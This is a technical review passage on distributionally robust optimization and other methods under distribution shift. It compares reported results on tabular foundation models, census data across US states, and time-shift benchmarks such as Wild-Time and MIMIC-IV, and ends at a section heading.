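*LimiX* (2025) introduces a foundation model of the same name and compares it with 14 other methods on ten TableShift tasks, using at most 10,000 training and 10,000 test rows per task. LimiX had an average AUC of 0.848 ID and 0.806 OOD, compared with 0.840 and 0.793 for CatBoost and 0.839 and 0.792 for a plain network. The plain network does about as well as boosted trees by AUC, and every method loses 4 to 6 points under the shift. Label shift cannot fully explain this loss, because AUC depends only on ranking and a change in the share of positive examples does not directly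 affect it.

*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, July 2026) tested nine foundation models with default settings on HELOC, voting and lead exposure. LimiX and Google's TabFM required too much computation to run on voting. AUC was generally lower on the new domain, with gaps between 0.003 and 0.060 depending on the type of shift. As in TableShift, models that scored higher in-distribution also tended to score higher out-of-distribution, but their gaps were not consistently smaller.

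Lead exposure had the largest drop in AUC. In the original benchmark, nearly every method had the same accuracy on this task, 97.1% ID and 92.0% OOD, because always predicting "no" scores that well. The models are worse at identifying which children are at risk when the children come from poor households, and AUC shows this where accuracy did not. HELOC had a much larger gap in accuracy than lead exposure but a smaller one in AUC, which is consistent with label shift causing most of its accuracy gap.

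Loza and colleagues also conclude that pre-training on real tables does not make models more robust than pre-training on synthetic ones. This comparison is unreliable because they count TabFM as pre-trained on real data in one part of the paper and describe its training data as synthetic in another.

In June 2026, *Beyond IID* compared 11 models on 142 datasets and found that boosted trees and ordinary neural networks still outperformed open foundation models when the test data came from unseen groups. By September, *TabPFN-3.5* reported that its foundation model matched the best of these older methods on such datasets with up to 100,000 rows, although the evaluation gave the model the group identifiers on some of them.

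None of these four evaluations includes a DRO method, so they cannot show whether a robust objective would help a foundation model. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* applies DRO to such models and reports higher average worst-group accuracy with the adaptation than without it.

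## Shifts between US states in census data

A model trained on census data from one US state can lose accuracy in another because the population differs, for example in age or education, or because people with the same recorded features have different outcomes. Three studies have tested DRO on such shifts. Without group labels or data from the target state, DRO did about as well as ordinary networks on average, and sometimes much worse. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy considerably when researchers supplied groups that combined sex or race with the outcome.

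### The same features, different incomes

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), Liu, Wang and colleagues trained models on data from Californians to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then tested the models on data from Puerto Rico, which they count as a state. The two populations have a similar mix of sex and race but very different incomes.

| Share of people in the data | California | Puerto Rico |
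|---|---|---|
| White men | 33.1% | 35.3% |
| Nonwhite men | 19.7% | 18.2% |
| White women | 28.7% | 31.2% |
| Nonwhite women | 18.5% | 15.3% |
| Income above $50,000 | 41.1% | 10.6% |

The relation between features and income differed most for college-educated women over 30 who worked full time in fields such as management, finance, law and education. As an invented example, suppose 60% of people with one such profile earn more than $50,000 in California but only 30% do in Puerto Rico. The better prediction for that profile is then "yes" in California, which is right 60% of the time, and "no" in Puerto Rico, which is right 70% of the time, so no single prediction is best in both places.

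To measure how much of a loss in accuracy comes from such changes, Liu and colleagues compare the two places on the kinds of people they share. If $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the frequencies of features $x$ in the two places, the shared population has frequencies proportional to

$$\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)},$$

which is small wherever either frequency is small. The California model's error on this population is then estimated twice, with Californian outcomes and with Puerto Rican ones. The difference between the two errors is the part of the loss due to the changed outcome relation, and the rest is due to the change in who is in the data. By this method, the changed relation accounts for 89% of a 10.3-point drop in accuracy.

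The result depends on which features the data include. When Liu and colleagues added a feature for English proficiency, the drop shrank to 2.1 points. Part of the apparent change in how the features relate to the outcome was therefore a change in who was in the data, which could not be seen without that feature. Adding the same feature made no significant difference in South Dakota.

### Regret relative to the best model for the target

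A drop in accuracy can also mean that outcomes in the new state are harder to predict. Liu and colleagues therefore use relative regret, which compares the transferred model $f_P$ with the best model for the target distribution $Q$:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(f_P)]}{\min_f\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(f)]}-1.$$

Here the loss $\ell$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, so a regret of 100% means twice as many errors as necessary.

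Boosted trees (XGBoost) trained on Californians had an error rate of 28.3% in Puerto Rico. Predicting "no" for everyone there would have an error rate of only 10.6%, so the regret is at least 167%. Regret was small between demographic groups in Adult, COMPAS and the other tabular datasets in Gardner and colleagues' 2022 study, which suggests that the relation between features and outcome changes little between those groups.

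### DRO on seven shifts

Liu and colleagues' WhyShift benchmark has 22 settings from five datasets on income, changes of address, public health insurance, traffic accidents and taxi rides. Liu and colleagues compared 22 methods, including CVaR and chi-square DRO with and without DORO (which ignores the highest losses), and group DRO with men and women as the groups. All the DRO methods used plain neural networks.

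Liu and colleagues tried up to 200 configurations of each method for each pair of source and target. For the DRO methods, they started the search from the ten best configurations of the plain network. They then selected the configuration with the best accuracy on validation data from the source. The table shows accuracy on the target for the seven shifts they examined most closely.

| Prediction | Shift | Drop due to changed relation | Plain network | CVaR DRO | Chi-square DRO | Group DRO | XGBoost |
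|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York City to Bogotá | 100% | 73.8 | 73.8 | 73.0 | – | 73.0 |
| Income above $50,000 | California to Puerto Rico | 89% | 68.9 | 71.7 | 73.2 | 71.9 | 71.7 |
| Same address a year ago | Mississippi to Hawaii | 82% | 76.4 | 78.3 | 78.4 | 78.5 | 71.2 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 62% | 66.4 | 61.7 | 60.9 | 65.8 | 70.1 |
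| Severe traffic accident | California to Oregon | 60% | 63.5 | 64.8 | 64.0 | – | 65.4 |
| Public health insurance | New York State, 2010 to 2017 | 13% | 70.5 | 67.5 | 64.2 | 68.3 | 71.6 |
| Income above $50,000 | Younger to older Californians | 0% | 81.6 | 81.4 | 81.2 | 81.6 | 81.6 |

DRO's best results are in Puerto Rico and Hawaii, where the relation between features and outcome changed a lot, but neither result is strong evidence that it learned a more robust relation. In Puerto Rico, chi-square DRO beat the plain network by 4.3 points, but logistic regression matched it at 73.2%, and all three were far below the 89.4% that always predicting "no" would score. In Hawaii, all five DRO methods scored between 78.3% and 78.6%, and chi-square DRO with DORO had a standard deviation of 0.0. These results would be expected if the models predicted "same address" for nearly everyone, which was more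 accurate in Hawaii than the patterns XGBoost had learned in Mississippi.

Liu and colleagues created the shift from younger to older Californians artificially, by changing the age mix while keeping the state the same, so the relation between features and outcome stayed nearly constant. DRO did no better than the plain network on this shift either.

Testing on all the other states gives a more reliable comparison. The next table shows Liu and colleagues' results, averaged over four source states per task and 50 target states per source. The boosted-tree results are for LightGBM because the published XGBoost average for California, 72.5%, appears to be an error.

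| Method | Income | Change of address | Public health insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 76.9 | 72.7 | 76.2 |
| CVaR DRO | 76.6 | 72.8 | 74.9 |
| CVaR DRO with DORO | 75.8 | 72.9 | 73.1 |
| Chi-square DRO | 76.5 | 72.9 | 75.4 |
| Chi-square DRO with DORO | 76.1 | 72.7 | 70.0 |
| Group DRO | 76.8 | 72.7 | 73.9 |
| LightGBM | 76.9 | 74.1 | 77.4 |

No DRO method beat the plain network by more than 0.2 points on any task, and all five did worse on health insurance. DRO did not clearly improve accuracy in the worst target state either. On income, accuracy in the worst state averaged 70.2% for the plain network, 70.4% for group DRO, 70.3% for CVaR DRO and 69.4% for chi-square DRO. The DORO versions of CVaR and chi-square DRO both averaged about 67%.

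### Rankings under a changed outcome relation

XGBoost did better than every DRO method in the Louisiana test but worse than all of them in Hawaii, so accuracy in the source state is a poor predictor of which method will work best in the target state. Across all configurations, a linear fit between source and target accuracy explained 84% of the variance for the shift from younger to older Californians and 75% for the shift from 2010 to 2017, but only 37% for the shift to Hawaii and 19% for the shift to Puerto Rico.

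Changes in the relation between features and outcome were common. When XGBoost predicted income across states, its accuracy fell by more than 5 points for 69 source-target pairs, and a change in this relation accounted for most of the drop in 67 of them. The seven main settings contain 169 pairs. For those with drops above 8 points, the paper gives inconsistent figures for how often the changed relation accounted for most of the drop, 80% in one place and 87.2% in another.

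Choosing models by worst-group accuracy instead of average accuracy made little difference in the Puerto Rico test when the validation data came from California. Choosing them on Puerto Rican data substantially improved both the DRO methods and the tree ensembles. Some of the trained models were therefore better suited to Puerto Rico, but they could not be identified from the Californian data.

### A few labelled examples from the target

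*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to 7,650 pairs of states on the same three census tasks. It included five DRO methods: CVaR, chi-square, two that define their uncertainty sets with the Kullback–Leibler and Wasserstein distances between distributions, and one that combines several such distances.

The paper's own approach writes each person's features as a short text and uses a language model to turn the text into a list of 4,096 numbers, called an embedding. A small neural network then makes the prediction from the embedding. The language model's general knowledge is meant to make up for some of the information missing from the table. Every method could use 32 labelled examples from the target state to choose its hyperparameters, and the adapted version also continued training on another 32.

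Zeng and colleagues scored each method by macro F1, which averages F1 over the two classes. They then counted how often each method was best, using only the pairs where the best method led by more than one point.

| Task | Embeddings best, no adaptation | Embeddings best, after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 85% | 86% |
| Change of address | 78% | 86% |
| Public health insurance | 45% | 56% |

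These figures imply that DRO was best in at most 14% of the income and address pairs and 44% of the insurance pairs after adaptation. Those percentages also include wins by boosted trees and standard networks, so DRO's true share is probably lower. The main charts compare average scores but show only CVaR DRO as a representative of the five.

Adaptation helped most where the relation between the features and the outcome changed most. On health insurance, it raised F1 by 5.4 points on the 500 state pairs with the largest changes, which put it 2.2 points above XGBoost. The average gain over all 2,550 pairs was only 1.2 points.

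The comparison with DRO is unequal, however, because the adapted network had twice as many target examples and different inputs. To check the effect of the extra examples, Zeng and colleagues gave the unadapted embedding network all 64 target examples for choosing hyperparameters. Adaptation still did significantly better on address changes and health insurance, but only marginally better on income. They did not test whether DRO would gain as much from embeddings or from further training on the target.

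### Robust adaptation of a foundation model

DR-TFM, introduced in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (October 2026), applies DRO to a foundation model without using data from the target state. The main experiments use TabPFN-3, which predicts a new row by comparing it with labelled training rows. The model represents the new row by a vector $u$ and training row $i$ by a vector $k_i$, and gives each training row an attention weight

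$$\alpha_i=\frac{\exp\big(k_i^\top(u\odot s(u))\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big(k_j^\top(u\odot s(u))\big)}.$$

The probability of each class is the total weight on training rows with that label. The function $s$ is a small network that rescales each coordinate of $u$, and the symbol $\odot$ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. DR-TFM retrains only $s$, which has 8,320 of the model's 53 million parameters. The version based on group DRO works as follows:

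1. Cluster the training rows of each class by their internal representations in TabPFN. The selection rule chose two clusters per class on every dataset, for a total of four estimated groups.
2. Keep 70% of the rows for making predictions and use the other 30% to compute each group's loss.
3. Update the group weights as in group DRO, with an adjustment for group size, and train $s$ on the weighted loss.
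4. Keep the model with the best worst-group validation accuracy over the estimated groups.

In a simulation with two large groups and two small ones, the median share of attention that small-group rows placed on their own group rose from 23% to 56%.

A second version of DR-TFM uses TabPFN to make separate predictions from subsets of the training rows, called sources. It then trains $s$ against the worst mixture of those predictions, while also allowing small changes to the input representations.

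The task in the state experiments is again to predict whether a person's income exceeds $50,000. For testing, the paper divides people into four groups by sex and income, and separately into four by race and income, then averages the worst-group accuracies from the two groupings. "Mean" accuracy weights all four groups equally, so it can differ from ordinary accuracy. Each cell below gives mean accuracy, then worst-group accuracy. The groups in the third and fourth columns come from two clustering methods.

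| Training and test states | Plain TabPFN | k-means groups | Mixture-model groups | Clustered sources | Random sources | True groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 78.2 / 59.9 | 78.8 / 70.4 | 79.2 / 71.3 | 79.5 / 69.3 | 79.4 / 70.3 | 79.6 / 76.4 |
| Massachusetts | 83.0 / 77.0 | 80.0 / 70.9 | 81.5 / 74.0 | 81.2 / 72.8 | 81.9 / 73.9 | 81.5 / 79.3 |
| Michigan | 77.7 / 63.5 | 78.9 / 71.9 | 78.7 / 71.3 | 79.3 / 71.4 | 78.9 / 71.1 | 78.6 / 76.1 |
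| Arizona to Massachusetts | 78.0 / 61.6 | 78.4 / 69.7 | 78.9 / 70.1 | 80.1 / 73.8 | 80.2 / 74.9 | 79.6 / 78.0 |
| Massachusetts to Michigan | 79.7 / 71.9 | 78.7 / 66.4 | 79.1 / 67.0 | 78.8 / 70.5 | 79.5 / 66.9 | 79.4 / 76.4 |
| Michigan to Arizona | 76.8 / 59.1 | 78.5 / 68.8 | 78.3 / 69.0 | 78.6 / 71.4 | 78.5 / 71.5 | 78.5 / 76.3 |

Without true groups, adaptation raised worst-group accuracy by 8 to 13 points in four of the six settings. But when the training data came from Massachusetts, all four variants without true groups lowered worst-group accuracy, by 3 to 6 points within the state and by 1 to 5 points in Michigan, and mean accuracy also fell. This may be partly because 47% of people in the Massachusetts data earn more than $50,000, so the two classes are nearly balanced and plain TabPFN already does fairly well on every group. With true groups, adaptation improved worst-group accuracy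 in both Massachusetts settings, so the estimated groups probably matched the groups used in testing poorly.

An ordinary network can get much of the benefit of true groups without a foundation model. When trained with group DRO on combinations of sex, race and income, it had an average worst-group accuracy of 78.0% within states and 76.0% across them, compared with 63.7% and 62.6% for ERM. Gardner and colleagues' 2022 study found no such advantage, but its groups did not include the outcome. When groups include income, a model that misclassifies many high-earning women scores badly on that group even if it is accurate for women overall. Model selection also favored group DRO, because only its models were chosen by worst-group accuracy.

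A chi-square version of DR-TFM, which reweights single examples instead of groups, had lower average worst-group accuracy than the same adaptation with ordinary average loss at every level of robustness tested.

### Choosing an uncertainty set without target data

The shift from California to Puerto Rico shows why knowing the training data well is not enough to choose an uncertainty set. Men make up about 53% of the data in both places. For group DRO over men and women, the mixture with Puerto Rico's proportions is therefore almost the same as the original Californian data, and still has far too many high earners to match Puerto Rico.

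CVaR DRO allows a wider set of reweightings. To match Puerto Rico's share of high earners, each Californian with an income of $50,000 or less would need about 1.52 times the usual weight, and each high earner about 0.26 times. CVaR's set includes this reweighting whenever $\alpha$ is 0.66 or less. But training puts the extra weight on whichever Californians the model predicts badly, whatever their income. Including a distribution like the target in the set gives an upper limit on the loss for that distribution, but does not make the model good for Puerto Rico.

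Estimated groups have a similar problem. On five other tabular datasets, raising the number of clusters per class from two to eight lowered DR-TFM's average worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 61.4%, but within the three states, the same change raised it from 71.1% to 72.6%.

A small random sample from the target can reveal a large change in outcomes. In a sample of 32 people, about three would earn more than $50,000 in Puerto Rico, compared with about 13 in California. But 32 people are too few to choose reliably between methods whose accuracy differs by two or three points, because the estimated accuracy of a model that is 75% accurate would have a standard error of about 8 points.

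## Wild-Time and other tests on later data

Models are often used on data from after they were trained, which can't be collected in advance. Group DRO treats past periods as an unordered set of groups, so it can't learn from the direction of past changes, though another method could in principle. On Wild-Time, the main benchmark of shifts over time, group DRO clearly lost to ERM on two of six tasks and did not clearly win on any. A study of intensive-care records also found no reliable gain. The changes that have helped since then are mostly to which past data a model learns from.

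### Six tasks with a cutoff year

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) defines six tasks on five datasets with dates. Models train on the earlier years and make predictions for the later ones.

| Task | Input | Prediction | Training years | Test years | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | US high school portrait | Gender | 1930–1970 | 1971–2013 | 14,901 |
| FMoW-Time | Satellite image | One of 62 land uses | 2002–2012 | 2013–2017 | 76,863 |
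| MIMIC readmission | Hospital diagnosis and treatment codes | Return within 15 days | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 116,565 |
| MIMIC mortality | Same codes | Death in the hospital | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 116,565 |
| HuffPost | News headline | One of 11 topics | 2012–2015 | 2016–2018 | 35,558 |
| arXiv | Title of a research paper | One of 172 subject categories | 2007–2016 | 2017–2022 | 1,017,448 |

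The paper describes the FMoW-Time cutoff in several ways, but its example counts fit the years in the table. The two MIMIC tasks use MIMIC-IV, a database from a Boston hospital that gives dates only as three-year blocks to protect patients' privacy. The score is accuracy on every task except mortality, where it is AUC multiplied by 100.

The main evaluation uses one fixed cutoff and reports both the average score across test periods and the score in the worst one. A second, streaming evaluation simulates a model that is updated regularly. At every time step, the model trains on the newest data and is then tested on the next few periods, such as the next ten years for Yearbook and the next three for HuffPost.

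Yao and colleagues chose each cutoff by trying several and keeping the one where ERM lost the most accuracy, so the benchmark's shifts are more harmful than those at a typical cutoff. To check that the later data were not simply harder, they also trained ERM on a mixture of data from all years. This raised average accuracy on the later years from 45.9% to 52.1% on arXiv and from 54.1% to 57.8% on FMoW-Time, and raised AUC for mortality from 72.9 to 91.0. But accuracy on readmission fell from 61.3% to 57.2%. They left a rainfall dataset out of the benchmark because mixing the years made little difference there, and the same test would have excluded readmission.

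### Turning time into groups

Group DRO needs groups, and a stream of dated examples has no natural boundaries between them. Yao and colleagues created groups with a sliding window. With $T$ time steps and a window of length $L$, the window can start at any step from 1 to $T-L+1$, so there are $T-L+1$ overlapping groups. For $T=7$ and $L=3$, the groups are:

- steps 1, 2 and 3
- steps 2, 3 and 4
- steps 3, 4 and 5
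- steps 4, 5 and 6
- steps 5, 6 and 7

That makes $7-3+1=5$ groups, although the paper's illustration of this case counts four.

Overlap between windows changes how much weight each step gets in training. If all steps have equally many examples and training draws equally from the five windows, steps 3, 4 and 5 each supply 20% of the draws, but steps 1 and 7 supply only 6.7% each. The most recent data are often the best guide to the future, yet step 7 gets less than half the 14.3% it would get if steps were sampled equally. Group DRO can raise the weight of the last window, but step 7 makes up only a third of that window, so its share can never exceed one third. If each step were its own group, step 7's share could reach 100%.

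Even when each group is a single time step, prioritizing the worst past period can increase the error on later data. Suppose the quantity to predict was 1 in the first year, 2 in the second and 3 in the third, and will be 4 in the fourth. The three past years supply 10%, 30% and 60% of the data, and the model must make the same prediction for every example. With squared error, ERM predicts the average, $0.1\times1+0.3\times2+0.6\times3=2.5$. Group DRO predicts 2, which minimizes the larger of the errors on the first and third years. In the fourth year, ERM's squared error is 2.25 and group DRO's is 4. A model trained only on the third year would have an error of 1. Group DRO does worst because it guards against a return to the first year's value, but the quantity keeps rising.

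### Results for ERM and group DRO

The next table shows the results of the fixed evaluation, averaged over three runs. The fourth column is group DRO's average minus ERM's, and the fifth is the standard error of that difference, calculated from the published standard deviations.

| Task | ERM, average | Group DRO, average | Difference | Standard error | ERM, worst period | Group DRO, worst period |
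|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 79.5 | 77.1 | −2.4 | 3.7 | 63.1 | 61.0 |
| FMoW-Time | 54.1 | 43.9 | −10.2 | 0.3 | 46.0 | 36.6 |
| MIMIC readmission | 61.3 | 56.1 | −5.2 | 3.2 | 59.5 | 53.1 |
| MIMIC mortality | 72.9 | 76.9 | +4.0 | 5.9 | 65.8 | 71.4 |
| HuffPost | 70.4 | 69.5 | −0.9 | 0.7 | 68.7 | 67.7 |
| arXiv | 45.9 | 39.1 | −6.9 | 0.6 | 44.1 | 37.2 |

Group DRO scored higher only on mortality, with an AUC of 76.88 against ERM's 72.89. But ERM's AUC had a standard deviation of 8.96 between runs, so three runs cannot show that the gain is real. The losses on FMoW-Time and arXiv are far too large to be chance, while the other three differences could be noise. Group DRO did no better by the worst-period score. That score measures performance in the worst future period, whereas group DRO is trained to do well in the worst past window. For readmission in the worst period, another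 table in the paper gives group DRO's accuracy as 54.7%, which is still below ERM's.

Yao and colleagues compared 13 methods, and none was best on every task. Averaging a network's weights during training did best on Yearbook (84.3%), and mixup, which blends pairs of training examples, did best on HuffPost (71.2%). CORAL had the highest AUC for mortality (78.0). Elastic weight consolidation, which trains on one period after another and limits changes to the parameters that mattered earlier, did best on readmission and arXiv. ERM did best on FMoW-Time. With this many methods and only three runs, some of these wins are probably due to chance.

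The streaming evaluation gave mostly similar results. Yao and colleagues also repeated the fixed evaluation with 30% of each training year's examples instead of 90%, and group DRO again did much worse on FMoW-Time (39.5% compared with 50.6%) and arXiv (39.7% compared with 46.1%).

### Changing the windows

Yao and colleagues also ran group DRO without the sliding windows and with windows that do not overlap. The table shows average scores on the later years.

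| Task | Unadapted group DRO | Overlapping windows | Separate windows | ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 76.2 | 77.1 | 76.9 | 79.5 |
| FMoW-Time | 42.5 | 43.9 | 48.7 | 54.1 |
| MIMIC readmission | 55.7 | 56.1 | 54.0 | 61.3 |
| MIMIC mortality | 74.9 | 76.9 | 72.8 | 72.9 |
| HuffPost | 68.3 | 69.5 | 68.4 | 70.4 |
| arXiv | 37.4 | 39.1 | 36.1 | 45.9 |

Overlapping windows raised the average on all six tasks, but only by 0.4 to 2.0 points, and did not change the comparison with ERM on any of them. On mortality, group DRO's advantage disappeared when the windows were separate.

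Yao and colleagues tried shorter windows on two datasets, with opposite effects. On Yearbook, accuracy fell from 77.1% with five-year windows to 72.8% with four-year windows and 73.4% with two-year windows. On FMoW-Time, it rose from 43.9% with three-year windows to 45.2% with two-year windows. These results don't suggest a single window length that works well on every dataset.

It is also unclear which groups some of these experiments used. The published settings list ten groups of five years for Yearbook, but 41 training years would give 37 overlapping five-year windows. For the MIMIC tasks, the settings list windows of three time steps, but the training data contain only two steps, each covering three years. Group DRO's one apparent win, on mortality, therefore comes from groups the paper does not define.

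### Why the losses on FMoW-Time and arXiv were so large

The passage of time explains little of the gap between Group DRO and ERM on FMoW-Time. On held-out images from the training years, Group DRO scored 46.6% and ERM scored 58.1%. This gap of 11.5 points is slightly larger than the gap on the later images.

Seven other methods score almost the same as group DRO on this dataset, between 44.0% and 45.0% on later images and around 47% on familiar years. Four of them train on one year after another, two use half of their training steps to learn from unlabeled images, and the last is IRM. These eight methods are so different that a problem with the training procedure is a more likely reason than their objectives for why they all lost about ten points.

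Incremental training is one possible explanation for group DRO's results. The main text of the paper describes training group DRO step by step through time, like the four year-by-year methods, but an appendix describes the fixed evaluation as a single run over all the training years. Step-by-step training, if it was used, might explain the result on FMoW-Time. It would not explain the result on arXiv, where the four year-by-year methods scored between 50.2% and 50.4%, well above ERM's 45.9%.

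Group DRO may also have learned too little from the data. Yao and colleagues trained it with the strong L2 penalty and early stopping that Sagawa and colleagues had recommended, while the standard setup for FMoW-Time has no L2 penalty. All methods were also trained only briefly. On FMoW-Time, they trained for 3,000 batches of 64 images, or about two and a half passes over the training set. On arXiv, they saw only 38% of the training titles, each once. Strong regularization helps when a network would otherwise memorize its training data, and these networks had little chance to do so.

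Tuning was also limited. Yao and colleagues describe a grid search for every method, using held-out data from the training years. But the learning rates they list for group DRO match the general ones on every task except Yearbook, where the rate is 0.1 instead of 0.001.

The choice of groups accounts for part of the FMoW-Time loss, since using separate windows recovered 4.8 of the 10.2 points. With separate windows, group DRO, CORAL and IRM all scored between 48.7% and 49.9%, about five points below ERM. The remaining gap therefore probably has a shared cause, possibly that all three methods draw equally from every window. Images from before 2009 make up 17% of the training set, but if training used all nine overlapping windows, at least 56% of the draws would come from those years. In WILDS, group DRO with years as groups lost only 1.5 points on similar images, although by a different measure.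 The worst-case objective itself is therefore unlikely to have caused a ten-point loss.

The evidence against group DRO is stronger on arXiv. It trailed ERM by 4.0 points on familiar years and by 6.9 on later ones, so the shift widened the gap. The three methods that use windows as groups have the three lowest scores of the 11 methods tested there. CORAL almost matched ERM on familiar years (53.3% versus 53.8%) but was 3.6 points behind on later ones. Making a model treat all past periods alike apparently hurt performance on this dataset. Methods that finished their training on the newest papers did best, as expected from the example with a trend.

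Lack of recent data cannot be the whole explanation. Drawing equally from the seven possible windows would cut the share of titles from 2016, the last training year, from 12% to about 4%. But unadapted group DRO did slightly worse still, even though it presumably draws equally from ten single years, which keeps the share near 10%.

### Intensive-care records by year group

Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, also used MIMIC-IV, but their networks used laboratory results, vital signs, prescriptions and demographic data as well as past diagnoses and procedures. Four hours after a patient entered intensive care, the networks predicted death within a week, a further stay of more than three days, the start of mechanical ventilation within a day, and sepsis within a week.

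The data are split by year into four groups, with about 9,000 to 10,300 patients in each for the mortality task. The study first measured how much accuracy a model loses if nobody updates it. The loss was largest for sepsis. On patients from 2017–2019, a network trained on 2008–2010 data had an AUC 0.090 lower than one trained on 2017–2019 data (95% interval 0.080 to 0.101).

Guo and colleagues give the example of 100 new patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, and a model that raises an alarm when the predicted risk is above 10%.

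| Training years | Patients' years | Sepsis cases missed, of 11 | False alarms, of 89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 2008–2010 | 4 | 25 |
| 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 | 5 | 32 |
| 2008–2016 | 2017–2019 | 3 | 29 |
| 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 4 | 23 |

The second experiment tested whether robust training could prevent the loss. Guo and colleagues trained networks on records from 2008–2016 with Group DRO, IRM, CORAL and two other distribution-matching methods, treating the three year groups as separate. They also trained versions of the three distribution-matching methods that added up to 1,500 unlabelled patients from 2017–2019. The baseline was ERM trained on the pooled records from 2008–2016. They trained 20 networks for each method and outcome, and used validation patients from 2014–2016, the years closest to the test period.

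None of the methods was reliably better than ERM. Across all methods and outcomes, the differences in AUC ranged from −0.003 to 0.050, and some methods did significantly better than ERM while others did significantly worse. Guo and colleagues call all the differences relatively small, but the largest is about the same as the biggest gain from adding the 2011–2016 records to ERM's training data (0.049). The range covers all the methods together, so it doesn't show how group DRO did on its own.

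The robust methods used the same network settings as ERM, and only one setting specific to each method was tuned, such as the strength of a penalty. The values chosen by validation tended to be so small that the methods hardly differed from ERM. Larger values did not improve performance, so poor selection does not explain the result.

Training on newer records helped far more consistently. ERM trained on 2008–2016 did better than ERM trained on 2008–2010, and ERM trained on 2017–2019 usually did better still, by as much as 0.071 for one outcome. In practice, a hospital could not have had the 2017–2019 records in time to train on them.

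On Wild-Time's mortality task, ERM's AUC fell by 18 points between familiar and later years. Guo and colleagues found little loss on mortality at the same hospital, although their patients, inputs and prediction times were different. Wild-Time's models rely entirely on diagnosis and treatment codes, and US hospitals replaced their coding system in October 2015, during the test period, so some of the shift may reflect record-keeping.

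### Giving recent periods more weight

Group DRO gives weight to the periods with the highest losses. Jeong, Johari and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, give weight to the periods most likely to resemble the next one. Their method, RIDER, minimizes a weighted average of the losses from the past $K$ periods. Counting back from the most recent period, $k=1$, the weights are

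$$\beta_k=a\cdot\frac{1}{K}+b\cdot\mathbf{1}[k=1]+c\cdot\frac{r^{k-1}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}r^{j-1}},\qquad a+b+c=1.$$

The first term gives all periods equal weight, the second adds weight to the latest period, and the third gives each period $r$ times the weight of the period after it. For example, with three periods, $a=c=0.5$, $b=0$ and $r=0.5$, the weights are 0.45, 0.31 and 0.24 from newest to oldest. Cross-validation sets the four constants.

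Old data may come from a different distribution, but discarding them leaves fewer examples and a noisier estimate. The best weights balance these two problems. If each period has few examples, the theory favors pooling all periods. If examples are plentiful and the distribution changes a lot between periods, it favors recent data. The theory assumes that the changes are random and not part of a lasting trend.

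On Yearbook, the researchers took networks that Yao and colleagues had trained and refitted the last layer with these weights. Accuracy on later portraits rose for ten of the 11 training methods, including ERM, which went from 80.9% to 84.0%. Group DRO was the exception, going from 76.4% to 76.2%. If the features in group DRO's network are less useful for later portraits, refitting the last layer can't improve them.

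ERM's gain is somewhat smaller than the 3.5-point standard deviation between the original runs. The experiment also does not separate the effect of the weights from that of refitting the last layer. On the volatility of 15 stock indices, RIDER was significantly better than equal weights or using only the last ten weeks, but no better than simple exponential weights, a standard tool in finance.

### Where the validation data come from

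People who train models on timestamped tabular data often hold out the newest records for validation because these should look most like future data, but this keeps the model from training on its most relevant examples. In *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, Cai and Ye (2025) measured how much this hurts performance on TabReD, a benchmark of tabular tasks whose test data come from a later period than the training data.

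They changed one feature of the split at a time and averaged the results over three kinds of neural network:

- Training on data right up to the start of the test period, with the same validation data, improved the score by 1.62%.
- Making the time gap between training and validation data more like the gap between training and test data improved it by 0.59%.
- Taking the validation data from before the training period instead of after it lowered the score by 0.91%, which is less than the gain from training on the newest data.

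These are relative changes in AUC or prediction error, not percentage points of accuracy.

The split they recommend therefore validates on the oldest records and trains on the newest. With a year of data, for example, a developer could validate on January and February and train on March to December, instead of training on January to October and validating on November and December. An older validation set can work because the distance between two distributions often depends mainly on how far apart they are in time. This reasoning is weaker if a sudden change occurs just before the test period.

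The new split improved scores by an average of 2.18% across 11 methods, and a random split improved them by 2.17%. But the random split made results much less stable, raising the standard deviation of scores between runs by 154% on average, compared with 17% for the new split. Boosted trees also improved, by 2.1% to 2.4%.

Cai and Ye also used each record's timestamp to give the models information about daily, weekly, monthly and yearly cycles. This improved performance by 0.54% on average across three networks, mostly because a plain network gained 1.31%. Using the raw timestamp as a numeric input slightly lowered performance. None of these experiments included DRO, but the improved split works with any training objective. A fair comparison of a robust objective with ERM would therefore give both the newest data.

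### Accuracy now and accuracy later

Network architecture also affects how quickly accuracy declines. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) trained many types of network on dated portraits, product reviews and paper abstracts. Each time, they trained on all data up to a given date and tested on every later period.

On Yearbook, two convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns everywhere in an image, had the highest accuracy on familiar years, at about 93%, but also the largest drop over time, at almost 14 points. A small plain network started at 69% and dropped only 7 points. Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the model with the best score at training time is often the least robust later. But the convolutional networks averaged 79% on future years, compared with 62% for the plain network, so a smaller drop did not mean better predictions, as with the shift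 gap in other benchmarks. The convolutional networks lost their advantage only in the most distant years, when every model's accuracy was close to chance.

Accuracy also changes partly because the data from some years is harder to classify. In Wild-Time, models did better on portraits from 1991–1996 than on those from 1981–1986, although the later portraits are further from the training data. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) proposes measures that separate a model's adaptation over time from the difficulty of each period's data, and tests them on Yearbook and FMoW-Time.

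### Is any method reliably better than ERM?

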